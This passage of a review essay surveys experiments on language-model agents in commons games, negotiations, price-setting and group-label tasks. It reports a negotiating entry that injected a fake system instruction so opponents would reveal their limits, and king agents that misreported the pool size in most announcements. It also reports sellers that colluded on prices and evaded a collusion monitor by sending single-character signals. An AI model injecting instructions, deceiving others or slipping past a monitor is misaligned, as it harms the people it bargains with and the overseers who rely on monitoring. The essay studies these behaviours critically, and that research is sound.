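The citizens did very well, though apparently more because they were patient than because they cared about the group. A group earns exactly 920 points if each member takes $15 for 11 months and $30 in the last. Groups of Llama, Grok and Gemini citizens earned exactly that in every run, and their members exceeded their fair share in one month out of 12. They seem to have preserved the pool until the last month, when it had no further use, and then emptied it.

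GPT-4o's king similarly took about $15 a month for most of the game and about $75 at the end. In one run, it explained that "there is no need to consider sustainability" in the final month. A steward responsible for the pool itself might have left some money in it.

### Greedy kings also hurt themselves

The rulers did badly out of the collapses, rather than getting rich at their subjects' expense. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and then nothing for the rest of the game, while one who takes only $15 earns 20 points and can do so again next month because the pool refills.

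GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first month, and the pool collapsed almost immediately. The king and his three peasants earned a total of 42 points, compared with 1,032 for four citizens running on the same model.

Unlike the fishermen of 2024, these agents had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when playing the king. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, and all six models Borah tested could calculate the next month's pool almost perfectly. The prompt may have encouraged the kings to be short-sighted, since it gave a formula for "your payoff this month" and set no goal for the whole game, but the citizens read the same formula and held back.

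The peasants were sometimes to blame when the pool collapsed. In o4-mini's runs, they took more than their fair share every month, and the pool usually collapsed in the first month. Gemini's peasants did the same, but its king took so little that the pool lasted the whole game in all five runs. He behaved much like a steward, although the prompt gave him the title of king and permission to take everything.

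A boss could take more than the others without ruining the pool. GPT-5's boss took about $30 every month while each worker took about $9. Together they took $57, just below the $60 the pool could replace. The boss earned 25.75 points in such a month and each worker earned 18.75.

### Taking away the crown

Perhaps the word "king" itself leads models to imitate greedy kings in books. To check this, Borah reran the king version with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, replacing "king" with "Agent D" and "peasant" with "Agent A". The rules stayed the same, and each model again played five games.

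| Model | Ruler's title | Runs lasting 12 months | Share of the remaining pool the ruler took |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | King | 5 of 5 | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | Agent D | 5 of 5 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | King | 0 of 5 | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Agent D | 0 of 5 | 98.3% |

The titles made almost no difference. The comparison changed the names while keeping payoffs fixed, which is rare in this field, but it covered only two old models. With the title "king", GPT-4o's survival rate was already at its maximum and GPT-4o-mini's at its minimum, so removing the title could not raise the first or lower the second. Still, if the word "king" had caused GPT-4o-mini to take too much, removing it should have made the pool last longer, and it did not. The ruler's share is a more sensitive measure, and for GPT-4o it could have risen or fallen.

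The test is evidence against a large effect of the word "king" in these two models. A smaller effect would be easier to see in o3 or DeepSeek, whose kings preserved the pool in some runs and destroyed it in others. It is also unclear whether the neutral prompt kept the phrase "sovereign right", which appears in the king's instructions and sounds royal on its own.

Replacing "king" with "Agent D" compares a title with no title. Human experiments on the names of games found little effect from comparisons of this kind, but sometimes found a clear difference between two names with opposite associations. A natural next step is to call the same ruler a steward. The agent would still move last and could still take everything, so any change in how much it took would be due to the name.

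### The limit on what a ruler can take

The boss and the king both move last and see what the others have taken. The main difference is that the boss cannot take more than $30. Across the six models in Borah's main comparison, the pool lasted an average of 8.23 months under a boss and 4.53 under a king. In 30 matched pairs of runs, it lasted longer under the boss in 22, equally long in 7 and longer under the king in 1. The difference was largest for GPT-5, whose pool lasted 12 months under a boss and 3.8 under a king.

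A king can take $75 in a month and a boss cannot, so the difference between their results is not a role effect at fixed payoffs. Even if a boss and a king reasoned in exactly the same way, their results could differ, because the limit would stop the boss from acting on a greedy decision.

The comparison also changes the titles, since workers become peasants when the boss becomes a king. Borah's test with neutral names suggests that the titles matter little, at least for the two models tested. Giving "Agent D" a $30 limit in some runs and no limit in others would isolate the effect of the limit.

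Citizens and bosses are more closely matched, because both can take at most $30 and have the same payoff formula. With a boss, 36 of 55 runs lasted, compared with 52 with citizens. But the boss also moves last and knows what everyone else has taken. Borah did not test this role without the title, so we can't tell whether the word "boss" contributed. To test this, one could call one citizen "boss" while all four still choose at the same time.

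Telling a language agent what powers it has can also work as a suggestion to use them. The king's prompt tells him that he may take everything "if you choose". In the version where he announces the size of the pool, it adds that his figure "does not need to match the true pool value". Kings running on the six main models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 announcements, usually one that was too low. They might have lied less if the prompt had only asked them to announce the pool's size. In those models, the power to lie did not significantly shorten the pool's life, which fell from 4.53 months to 3.83, but it helped kings take a larger share.

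### Managers who did not punish

The public goods game of Seyedin and colleagues, in which a manager can fine or reward the others, has the same problem. As described earlier, Grok's large increase in cooperation under a manager may have come mostly from being able to send messages. The results for Qwen support this. Groups of Qwen agents never contributed without a manager or messages. With messages alone, they contributed something in 62% of decisions. With messages and a Qwen manager, they did so in 56% to 76% of decisions, depending on how the group chose its manager.

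In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues put a manager running on one model in charge of four workers running on another. Qwen workers now cooperated 91% to 95% of the time, whether their manager was Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. Yet the managers spent nothing on punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings.

The managers' powers, including the power to punish, cannot explain the difference in cooperation, because Qwen managers had the same powers and got less cooperation from Qwen workers. The managers also played the game and sent messages, so they may have influenced the group by setting an example. Four Claude agents and one Qwen agent reached 99.5% cooperation with no manager. Seyedin and colleagues ran only two games for each of these combinations, so the precise percentages are not very reliable.

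Appointing a manager with no budget for fines or rewards could have isolated the effect of the title, but none of the 12 experiments did this. Ryan Faulkner and colleagues came closer in a 2026 version of the fishing game. Their agents elected a leader who guided the discussion but could not force anyone to comply, and each agent still decided how much to catch.

Paying the holder of an office can also change how agents behave. When Seyedin and colleagues gave the manager a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began privately offering deals, typically favours in exchange for votes, which they had not done when the job was unpaid. Claude and Qwen made deals even without a salary, and GPT-4o made none in either case. The title "manager" stayed the same, so the change came from the salary.

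### Would an agent give up its own place?

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that advice can change how an agent treats a shared resource. In Rehm's version of the fishing game, five agents each need seven units of fish a month to survive, and they can write laws and vote on them. In the harshest setting, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a month, which is enough for four agents but not five.

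To study the vote separately, Rehm showed agents a law that would permanently remove one named agent from the lake, either the voter or another agent. Rehm added different notes to the prompt and kept the rest, including the law, the same. Eight models cast 5,760 votes in all. The table shows how often they approved the law under five of the 12 versions of the prompt.

| Note in the prompt | Removing another agent, all settings | Removing itself, all settings | Removing itself when the lake cannot feed five |
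|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 34% |
| Duty to the community | 56% | 51% | 91% |
| Self-interest | 63% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Explanation of how the lake collapses | 56% | 21% | 48% |
| Removal requires a documented violation and a warning | 23% | 5% | 14% |

When the lake could not feed everyone, the notes about duty and self-interest moved the agents' willingness to leave from 2.5% to 91%. The same notes had little effect when there was plenty of fish. The agents mostly accepted their own removal only when it would help the others survive, so they were not just agreeing to any sacrifice.

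These notes are instructions rather than just titles. The note about duty called cooperation a virtue, endorsed removing agents when necessary and promised that sacrifice "will be rewarded" through the community's survival. The other told the agent to put its own survival first. Rehm calls the effect of the duty note an upper bound on what framing can do. That note is closer to "You are cooperative" than to "You are the steward", though a detailed description of a steward might well include the same ideas.

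The note explaining how the lake collapses had a smaller effect, but it had little to add because Rehm's basic prompt already said that the lake could support four agents and not five. In the original fishing game, many agents did not know how much they could safely take. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Silverio and colleagues' finding that numbers help more than ethical advice. A number helps an agent that wants to preserve the resource but does not know how, while an appeal to duty may help one that knows how but is unwilling to take less.

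The last row of the table perhaps best shows what an office could add, since a public official has procedures to follow as well as a title. Approval for removing another agent fell from 50% to 23% when a note listed a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning as requirements for removal. The proposed law met none of them. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive reduced approval only to 40%. A clear duty can therefore restrain an agent, but this too is advice that a title alone would not supply.

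Each vote was a single reply with no game before or after it, so it had no consequences. In the full simulation, agents often proposed laws that removed members, but rarely passed them when the ballot named who would be removed. Under majority voting in the harshest setting, only 1 of 40 runs lasted 12 months without anyone starving. When Rehm let one agent pass laws without a vote, 6 of 40 did. This difference could be due to chance, and deliberately removing an agent did not count as starvation. Even so, it suggests that concentrated power need not do the damage it did in SovSim. Unlike Borah's king, who could only take more for himself, Rehm's "dictator" could make rules for everyone.

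### Guards and prisoners

Roles might also create conflict even when resources aren't scarce. In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), Campedelli and colleagues tried out the roles of guard and prisoner. In one sample conversation, the guard orders the prisoner to clean a cell and calls him "you little worm". The prisoner objects to the guard's tone, but later answers "Yes, sir." In another, the prisoner politely thanks the guard, who tells him to save his thanks for someone who cares.

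The dialogue sounds like a prison film, as one would expect from a model continuing a familiar script. But examples cannot show that the titles caused the hostility. Testing that would require rerunning the conversation with the same agents under other titles, such as host and guest, with no personality descriptions and the same goals. Rudeness is also different from refusing to cooperate, since a guard can insult a prisoner and still grant a request. A prisoner who says "Yes, sir" may only be giving in to the guard's power.

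The human experiment behind this pairing had a similar problem. In Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, and many people took this as proof that the roles were enough to cause the mistreatment. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier reported from the experiment's archives that the organisers had given the guards a title and also told them how to treat the prisoners.

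## Negotiators and company agents who act for someone else

A negotiator acts for a principal, the person or firm it represents, and whatever it gives away belongs to that principal. This differs from the last section, where agents playing fishermen, bosses and kings acted for themselves and gave up their own money when they took less. A negotiator that cooperates readily with the other side may be doing its job badly, because the role may require hard bargaining.

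### One bargain, three interests

Suppose an agent is selling a machine for a firm. The machine costs the firm $80 to make and is worth $100 to the buyer, so any price in between benefits both the firm and the buyer, and their combined gain is $20. Leaving out a filter would save the firm $6 and make no difference to the buyer, but the machine would then do $15 of damage to the neighbours.

| Outcome | Seller's firm | Buyer | Neighbours | Total |
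|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sale at $90 | +10 | +10 | 0 | +20 |
| Sale at $97 | +17 | +3 | 0 | +20 |
| Sale at $87 without the filter | +13 | +13 | −15 | +11 |

An agent loyal to the firm prefers $97 to $90, while one trying to cooperate with the buyer prefers $90. The firm and the buyer both do better without the filter than with a sale at $90, so a study of only those two would count the deal without the filter as excellent cooperation, even though it harms the neighbours.

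Being tough is also different from being loyal. Suppose the firm makes $10 from a sale at $90 and $17 from a sale at $97, and the buyer is certain to accept $90. Demanding $97 earns more on average only if the buyer accepts it more than 59% of the time (10 divided by 17). An agent that demands $97 and loses half its sales earns the firm an average of $8.50 per negotiation, less than the $10 from asking $90. To judge a negotiator, we need to know both how often it reaches a deal and what it gets when it does.

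### Warm and dominant negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) measured both in a competition run from MIT. People from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini. In an earlier round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated with one another over an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations in total.

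Every entrant's agent played the same roles, such as landlord and tenant, with the same payoffs, and the entrant's prompt set the agent's style. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests). The competition therefore compares something like trait personas within a fixed role.

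The table shows how often agents reached a deal and how much an agent's earnings changed if its prompt scored 10 points higher for warmth.

| Negotiation | Average deal rate | Effect of warmth, all negotiations | Effect of warmth, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | +$1.20 | −$1.20 |
| Used chair | 68% | +$0.60 | No clear effect |
| Employment contract | 69% | +22 points | −7 points |
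| Rental contract | 63% | +45 points | −18 points |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached agreement more often, though they usually got less from each agreement. In the rental negotiation, the average agent earned about 1,900 points. Raising a prompt's warmth from 20 to 80 was associated with earning about 270 more points overall but about 107 fewer per completed deal. An earlier version of the analysis, which pooled the two contract negotiations, implies that the same increase in warmth raised the deal rate from about 60% to 70%.

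An agent's warmth helped the other side more than it helped the agent's own principal. In the rental negotiation, 10 points of warmth added about 46 points for the principal and 65 for the other side. Counting only completed deals, the principal lost about 17 points and the other side gained about as many. Warmth apparently helped by preventing breakdowns and did little to help the parties find better contracts.

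Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four negotiations. A ten-point increase in dominance added $0.80 to a completed chair deal and about 6 points to an employment contract, but had no clear effect in the other two negotiations. The gains are small, but the results suggest that an agent can press its principal's interests without making a deal less likely.

A negotiating agent can be warm and still push for value. One entry, "Therapist 2.0", scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt made rapport the main goal but also told it to get "every drop of value" from the deal. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. "The Art of the Deal", which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, was instructed to lie and threaten. Other agents often walked away, so it struggled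 to claim much value.

A warm negotiator with little dominance could lose its client money. "Mr. Nice Guy" offered a chair for $100. The buyer mentioned that a local shop sold a similar one for $120, which should have helped the seller, but Mr. Nice Guy came down to $80, thanking the buyer at every step. Partners similarly exploited highly agreeable agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this sale a client would have borne the loss.

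These results don't prove that warmth caused the better outcomes, because it was not assigned at random. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. For example, one entry that scored 0 for both warmth and dominance read, in full, "Be the worst negotiator possible". Together, the two traits explained at most about 1% of the variation in what agents earned. The model was also weak by current standards, and it was instructed to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. By contrast, *PieArena* (2026) reports that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students, and a model that negotiates this well may depend less on advice about style.

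The entrants do not seem to have expected warmth to help, perhaps because hard bargaining looks more loyal to the person an agent represents. After seeing the first-round results, those who competed in both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant for the final.

An agent can also harm its principal by being helpful to an opponent. An entry called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to their best and final. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". Agents that complied revealed their principals' limits. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on opponents. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared privately before each negotiation, which included setting a point at which it would walk away. It reached agreement in 81% of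 its negotiations while still claiming a large share of the value.

### Greedy parties in a larger negotiation

With more than two parties, the effect of a greedy negotiator depends on whether it moves first. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) introduced a game in which six parties negotiate over five issues, and *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated it with various parties acting greedily or trying to sabotage the talks. The parties reached agreement less often when the first party to move was greedy, or when all of them were, than when only one later-moving party was greedy.

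With some models, a greedy environmental league that did not move first seemed to make broad agreement more common. The reproduction suggests that the other parties may have responded by making concessions earlier. If so, the league's greed benefited its members without harming the talks, but it left the other parties worse off. A cooperative league was more willing to compromise and got less for itself.

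The league represented the same organisation in both cases, and only the instruction about how to behave changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about attitudes within a role than about the role of environmental league.

### When cooperation is collusion

Pricing agents are a harder case, because cooperation between sellers, which would count as a success in an ordinary social dilemma, harms their customers. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a month if both keep prices high and $6 if they compete. A seller that undercuts the other earns $15 that month, but the rival then competes from the next month on. An agent that maximises only this month's profit will undercut. Over a year, though, undercutting earns 15 + (11 × 6) = $81, while keeping prices high earns $120. Sellers can keep prices high in this way without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

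In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents set prices repeatedly without knowing the demand formula. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers prompted "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "myopic" agents to do so over a short one.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
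| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Telling an agent how long a period to maximise profit over is an instruction about its goal, and every agent had the same job. Patience preserved the lake for everyone in the fishing game, but here it helped the sellers take more from their customers.

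A company can't assume that telling its agents not to collude will work. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended towards tacit collusion even when instructed not to collude. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. The two results need not conflict, since they involve different models.

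The instruction "Do not collude" may also be too vague, since it doesn't specify what price to charge, just as "steward" doesn't specify how much fish to catch. An agent that has never contacted its rival might reasonably treat its pricing as compliant, particularly since tacit collusion is largely legal. One test would be to tell agents to choose the price that would earn the most this month given the rival's current price, and check whether this works where the general prohibition fails.

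*Collusion Risks* argues that regulators cannot rely on an agent's prompt or its reasoning as evidence of intent. In its experiments, researchers steered agents towards very collusive or very competitive prices, and another language model could not tell which from the agents' reasoning. The paper therefore recommends that agents pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. It also considers the objection that the law already tolerates tacit collusion between people, and replies that the law does so because people find such collusion hard to sustain, which may not be true of AI agents.

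That seems a good argument for testing agents, but a weaker one for the paper's recommendation that regulators assume by default that reasoning agents will collude. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, collusion largely disappeared with five sellers. It was also weak when a language agent faced a simpler learning algorithm, with prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But using different models does not always prevent collusion. When a 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

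### The chief executive and the regulator

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an agent whose principal's interests conflict with the public's. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each seller's prompt described it as "the only representative of our company" and included an instruction to secure maximum profit. The sellers could message one another.

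In some sessions, the sellers also received a message from their chief executive, who said management was tracking the average price of their trades and an agent without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". In other sessions, the prompt warned that sellers caught colluding would lose their trading licences, and another agent monitored their messages. If the monitor found strong evidence of collusion, it cut all further messages to five characters.

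| Added to the sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $90.52 | $451 |
| Oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Both | $96.16 | $450 |

Oversight lowered prices by about $4 when the sellers were under no special pressure, but made almost no difference once the chief executive had threatened them. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the agents prioritized satisfying their boss over avoiding punishment.

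The higher prices did not clearly benefit the companies. The sellers' total profit appeared to fall, though profits varied so much between sessions that this could be chance. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that the sellers made roughly 43 trades with nothing added and 23 under pressure. The buyers' total gain fell from about $400 to $90. The agents raised the average price, which their boss was tracking, but did no better on the goal in their prompt.

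High prices do not prove collusion either. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that each threatened seller may have refused to lower its price without any agreement. However, another language model rated the sellers' reasoning as showing more signs of coordination. After the monitor restricted their messages, some sellers still sent single characters such as a downward arrow, which could be a suggestion to lower prices. One seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

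The role of company representative stayed the same throughout, so it did not cause these differences. The chief executive's message was an instruction backed by a threat, and the oversight combined a warning with a real power to restrict messages, much like the managers' power to impose fines in the public goods game. Measuring the role's effect would require comparing "the only representative of our company" with another role, such as an independent trader, while keeping the goal, the threats and the monitor the same.

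### What people expect of an agent acting for them

A human agent can sometimes excuse a hard bargain by citing a duty to a client. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked whether people judge a language model differently when it acts for someone. They showed 1,153 people in Britain every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Some participants read that a person had chosen the division, and others read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants rated how socially appropriate each division was and could earn a bonus if their answer matched the most common one.

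Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, but they judged the model more harshly for 8 of the 11 possible divisions, including the equal one. On a scale from −1 to 1, its ratings were about 0.2 lower for giving the recipient £4 or £5, but not significantly lower for giving £8 or more. Delegating the decision therefore did not make a selfish offer more acceptable.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They thought it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They seem willing to let a model defend its principal's interests even when this leaves both sides worse off.

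People thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from the model than the same offer from a person, but only when the offer gave the responder more than half. For low offers, the difference was not significant. This is odd, because one might expect people to object most to a machine's unfair offers. Perhaps turning down a generous person seems rude, and people worry less about being rude to a machine.

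These experiments measured what people consider appropriate, which may differ from how they would treat an agent in a real negotiation. The experiments also compared a person deciding for themselves with a model deciding for someone else. They included no human agent, such as a lawyer or broker, so we can't tell whether the lower ratings reflect objections to AI or to delegation.

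## Community members and group labels

Unlike a negotiator, which is loyal to its principal, a member of a group may be loyal to everyone who shares its label and indifferent to everyone else. Assigning a group label can therefore increase cooperation with some agents and reduce it with others.

Even a trivial distinction can lead people to favor their own group. In the minimal-group experiments of the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted participants by criteria such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then divided rewards between anonymous members of the two groups and kept nothing. Participants gave more to their own group, and some gave it less than they could have in order to widen its lead over the other group.

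### Cooperation inside and across groups

Expectations can explain this pattern, as they can explain the effect of a game's name. A player may cooperate with members of its group and defect against outsiders because the labels lead it to expect the same from them. Group identity could also change the player's utility function, so that it values a member's gain more than an outsider's.

Group labels can lower overall cooperation even if they raise it within groups as much as they reduce it between groups, because there can be more pairs between groups than within them. Two groups of four, for example, have 12 pairs within groups and 16 between them. If labels raised cooperation by 20 percentage points in the 12 pairs and lowered it by 20 points in the 16, average cooperation across all pairs would fall by about 3 points.

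In one simulation, showing language agents each other's group labels lowered trust between groups and did not raise it within them. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, gave each of 20 agents one of two invented labels, Kappa or Tilon, and had them interact for 500 turns. On each turn, an agent chose an action toward a randomly selected partner, such as cooperating, complimenting or criticising. The program kept trust scores between 0 and 1, which rose after friendly acts. When agents running on Falcon-3-10B could not see the labels, trust averaged 0.671. When they could, trust was 0.670 between agents with the same label and 0.624 between agents with different labels.

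Lee tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. All six favoured their own group when labels were visible and neither group when labels were hidden. The agents mostly showed this bias by choosing neutral acts instead of friendly ones towards outsiders. They did not criticise or gossip more, so an auditor who only counted types of action would have missed the bias.

When Lee limited agents to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of their turns, favouritism did not rise significantly in any model, although theories of human group conflict predict that scarcity makes it worse.

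Every prompt also included the agent's current trust scores, which the label had influenced. By turn 400, an agent might be responding to the label or to its record of past treatment.

### What happens when giving has a cost

Chen separated the two influences. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds of the task described earlier, dividing points between a member of their own group and an outsider. A log showed each agent what it had given and received, and which group everyone belonged to. Each agent then made separate decisions with or without the log and with or without the labels. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the fellow group member minus the points given to the outsider.

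In the costless version of these decisions, the agent had to give away all ten points, while in the costly version it could keep some. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect, the median effect of a bare label fell from about 6 points in the costless version to about 2 in the costly one. The effect of history typically rose from about 1 point to between 3.5 and 8. GPT-5.6 Terra, the earlier example of a ceiling, is an extreme case of this pattern.

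Part of the effect seen when agents had no points at stake came from the prompt's wording, which told them "you receive nothing either way". Deleting that sentence cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to 25%, even though agents still could not keep any points.

The fall in the label effect from 6 points to 2 also overstates how much the label weakened, because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide between the other two. In one costly variant, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. If they split points evenly when labels were hidden, then with labels visible they gave roughly 4.3 points to the member and 1.7 to the outsider, so the member received about two and a half times as much.

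The same problem inflates the effect of history. Without a log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With a log, most models kept no more than 2.8. Suppose an agent always gives its own group five-sixths of the points it gives away. Its favouritism score is 2 if it gives away 3 points, and 6 if ten friendly rounds lead it to give away 9. History would then appear to add 4 points of favouritism, though the agent has only become more generous.

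### Is favouritism conformity?

Chen argues that agents favour their group because they have watched its members favour one another, not because they have a built-in attachment to it. They extend this treatment to strangers who carry the group's label, but an individual's own record can override the label.

To test this, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted ones and had agents make the costly decision. The table shows favouritism in points, where a negative number means that agents favoured the outsider. In the last column, each group favoured its own members, but the particular member had been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider had been generous.

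| Model | Own group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

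The third column of numbers is strong evidence against a fixed loyalty, since all 18 models favoured the other group after watching their own group do so. Models that merely recited Tajfel's result would have favoured their own group instead. It was reasonable to suspect recitation, because in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.22 to 0.25 on an index of favouritism in the classic version of the experiment, but only 0.13 to 0.15 in a counterfactual version.

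It is less clear that the agents were conforming. In the scripted test, they chose between peers they knew, with the labels hidden. An agent that repaid whoever had been generous to it could produce similar results. The last column supports this reading, since the individual's record outweighed the group's behaviour in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The group's behaviour had more influence only in the four smallest. When Chen hid the labels and also gave the candidates new names, favouritism nearly disappeared in 14 of the 15.

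Repayment can't explain all of the favouritism. When agents saw a log of only their own past gifts, with nothing about what they had received, most models still favoured their group by about 5 points. They might have been staying consistent with their own past behaviour, which is not quite conformity to a group either. GPT-6 Astra fits Chen's account better, since it showed 0.2 points of favouritism after seeing only its own record and 5.0 after seeing only everyone else's.

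The best evidence that agents learn something about the group as a whole is how they treat newcomers. After the real rounds, Chen introduced two newcomers who had labels but no record, and who had never given the agents anything. Thirteen of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the newcomer from their own group more than they had before the rounds. One could rule out a remaining loyalty to the label by showing agents their own group favouring outsiders before introducing the newcomers.

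Another experiment also suggests that conformity explains favouritism better than repayment does. For five rounds, two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. By round 30, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its group was 2.3 points if nobody had tried to repair the damage, 6.1 if the offenders had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand gave the agent no points, but it restored favouritism more than returning the points did.

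Chen expected an agent to treat its whole group better after a member won a prize and shared it, but only the two smallest models changed how they treated other members. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour rather than from a single act. This explanation is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

Agents' statements about their loyalty also predicted their actions poorly. When another group persecuted theirs, no GPT-4.1 agents said they would leave. But when Chen let them give up three points to leave, with a neutral third group available, all of them left.

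### Models that split the points evenly

Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no label effect in either version of the task. In the main experiment, Astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies.

This apparent commitment to fairness was fragile in Astra and Sonnet. Both favoured their own group by more than 5 points after a scripted history in which each group favoured itself. In the real rounds, they had started by splitting evenly, so they only ever saw even splits. A population that mixed Astra with more partisan models might therefore divide into camps, although Astra on its own would not. Opus, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

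For some weaker models, the results depend on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to about zero. Nine stronger models showed a clear effect under all four wordings Chen tried.

### Factions among agents with one goal

Labels can also harm cooperation when no agent gains from favouring a group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models into two games that the whole group won or lost together. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the vote, and any leader was as good as any other. In the other, they voted to remove members one at a time until only a few remained. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two others.

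In the first condition, agents saw no labels. In the second, each agent learned its own model family and everyone else's. In the third, the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false one, and in the fourth they used colours such as teal and coral.

Del Giudice and colleagues then looked for clusters of agents that voted alike and scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Without labels, the scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. With true family labels, they were 0.24 to 0.53 in the election and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. Shuffled labels gave similar scores in the removal game and somewhat lower ones in the election. With colour labels, one score reached 0.95. The agents were therefore following the labels they saw, because when the labels were false, they could hardly have been recognising their own family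 by its writing.

On average, groups with labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, the units of text that a model generates. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

Factions can block a decision by voting as blocs. In a group of three families of three, a leader needs seven votes. If every family backs its own candidate, each candidate gets three, and even two families together have only six. In the removal game, which must end with three survivors, two families can combine to remove the third, but removing anyone else then takes four votes, and each remaining family has three. Real groups were less rigid and usually reached a decision.

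### Why the label mattered there

These results can be reconciled with Chen's finding that a label has rather little effect once an agent stands to lose something by its decision. The whole group suffers if it fails to agree, but voting for an agent with the same label does not directly harm the voter, so the election resembles Chen's task in which agents had nothing to lose.

The agents also had little else to base their choice on. If nine candidates are equally good, even a slight preference for one's own label can decide the choice. In Chen's costly task, by contrast, an agent had the obvious alternative of keeping the points.

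The label may have started the split, and repeated voting may then have deepened it. Once a few agents have voted with their own family, the others can see a pattern and follow it. In Chen's experiment, two rounds of history were enough to bring GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism close to its maximum. First-round votes would help to test this explanation, because no agent has yet seen anyone else vote.

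The choice of models could matter too. Del Giudice and colleagues used open models with at most 36 billion parameters, so the election would be worth repeating with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which ignored bare labels in Chen's tasks. Another useful control would be to give every agent a different colour. If those groups were also slow, some of the slowdown would come from having an extra detail to discuss rather than from factions.

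Hiding the labels may not prevent every split. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) modelled agents that learn from those they trust and come to trust those they agree with. In their simulations, the agents could divide into two hostile camps even when none had a group bias. When some agents were biased, the camps could line up with arbitrary labels. The simulated agents were mathematical, but a language model's opinions and trust also changed in the predicted direction in most of the researchers' tests.

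### Whose answer to believe

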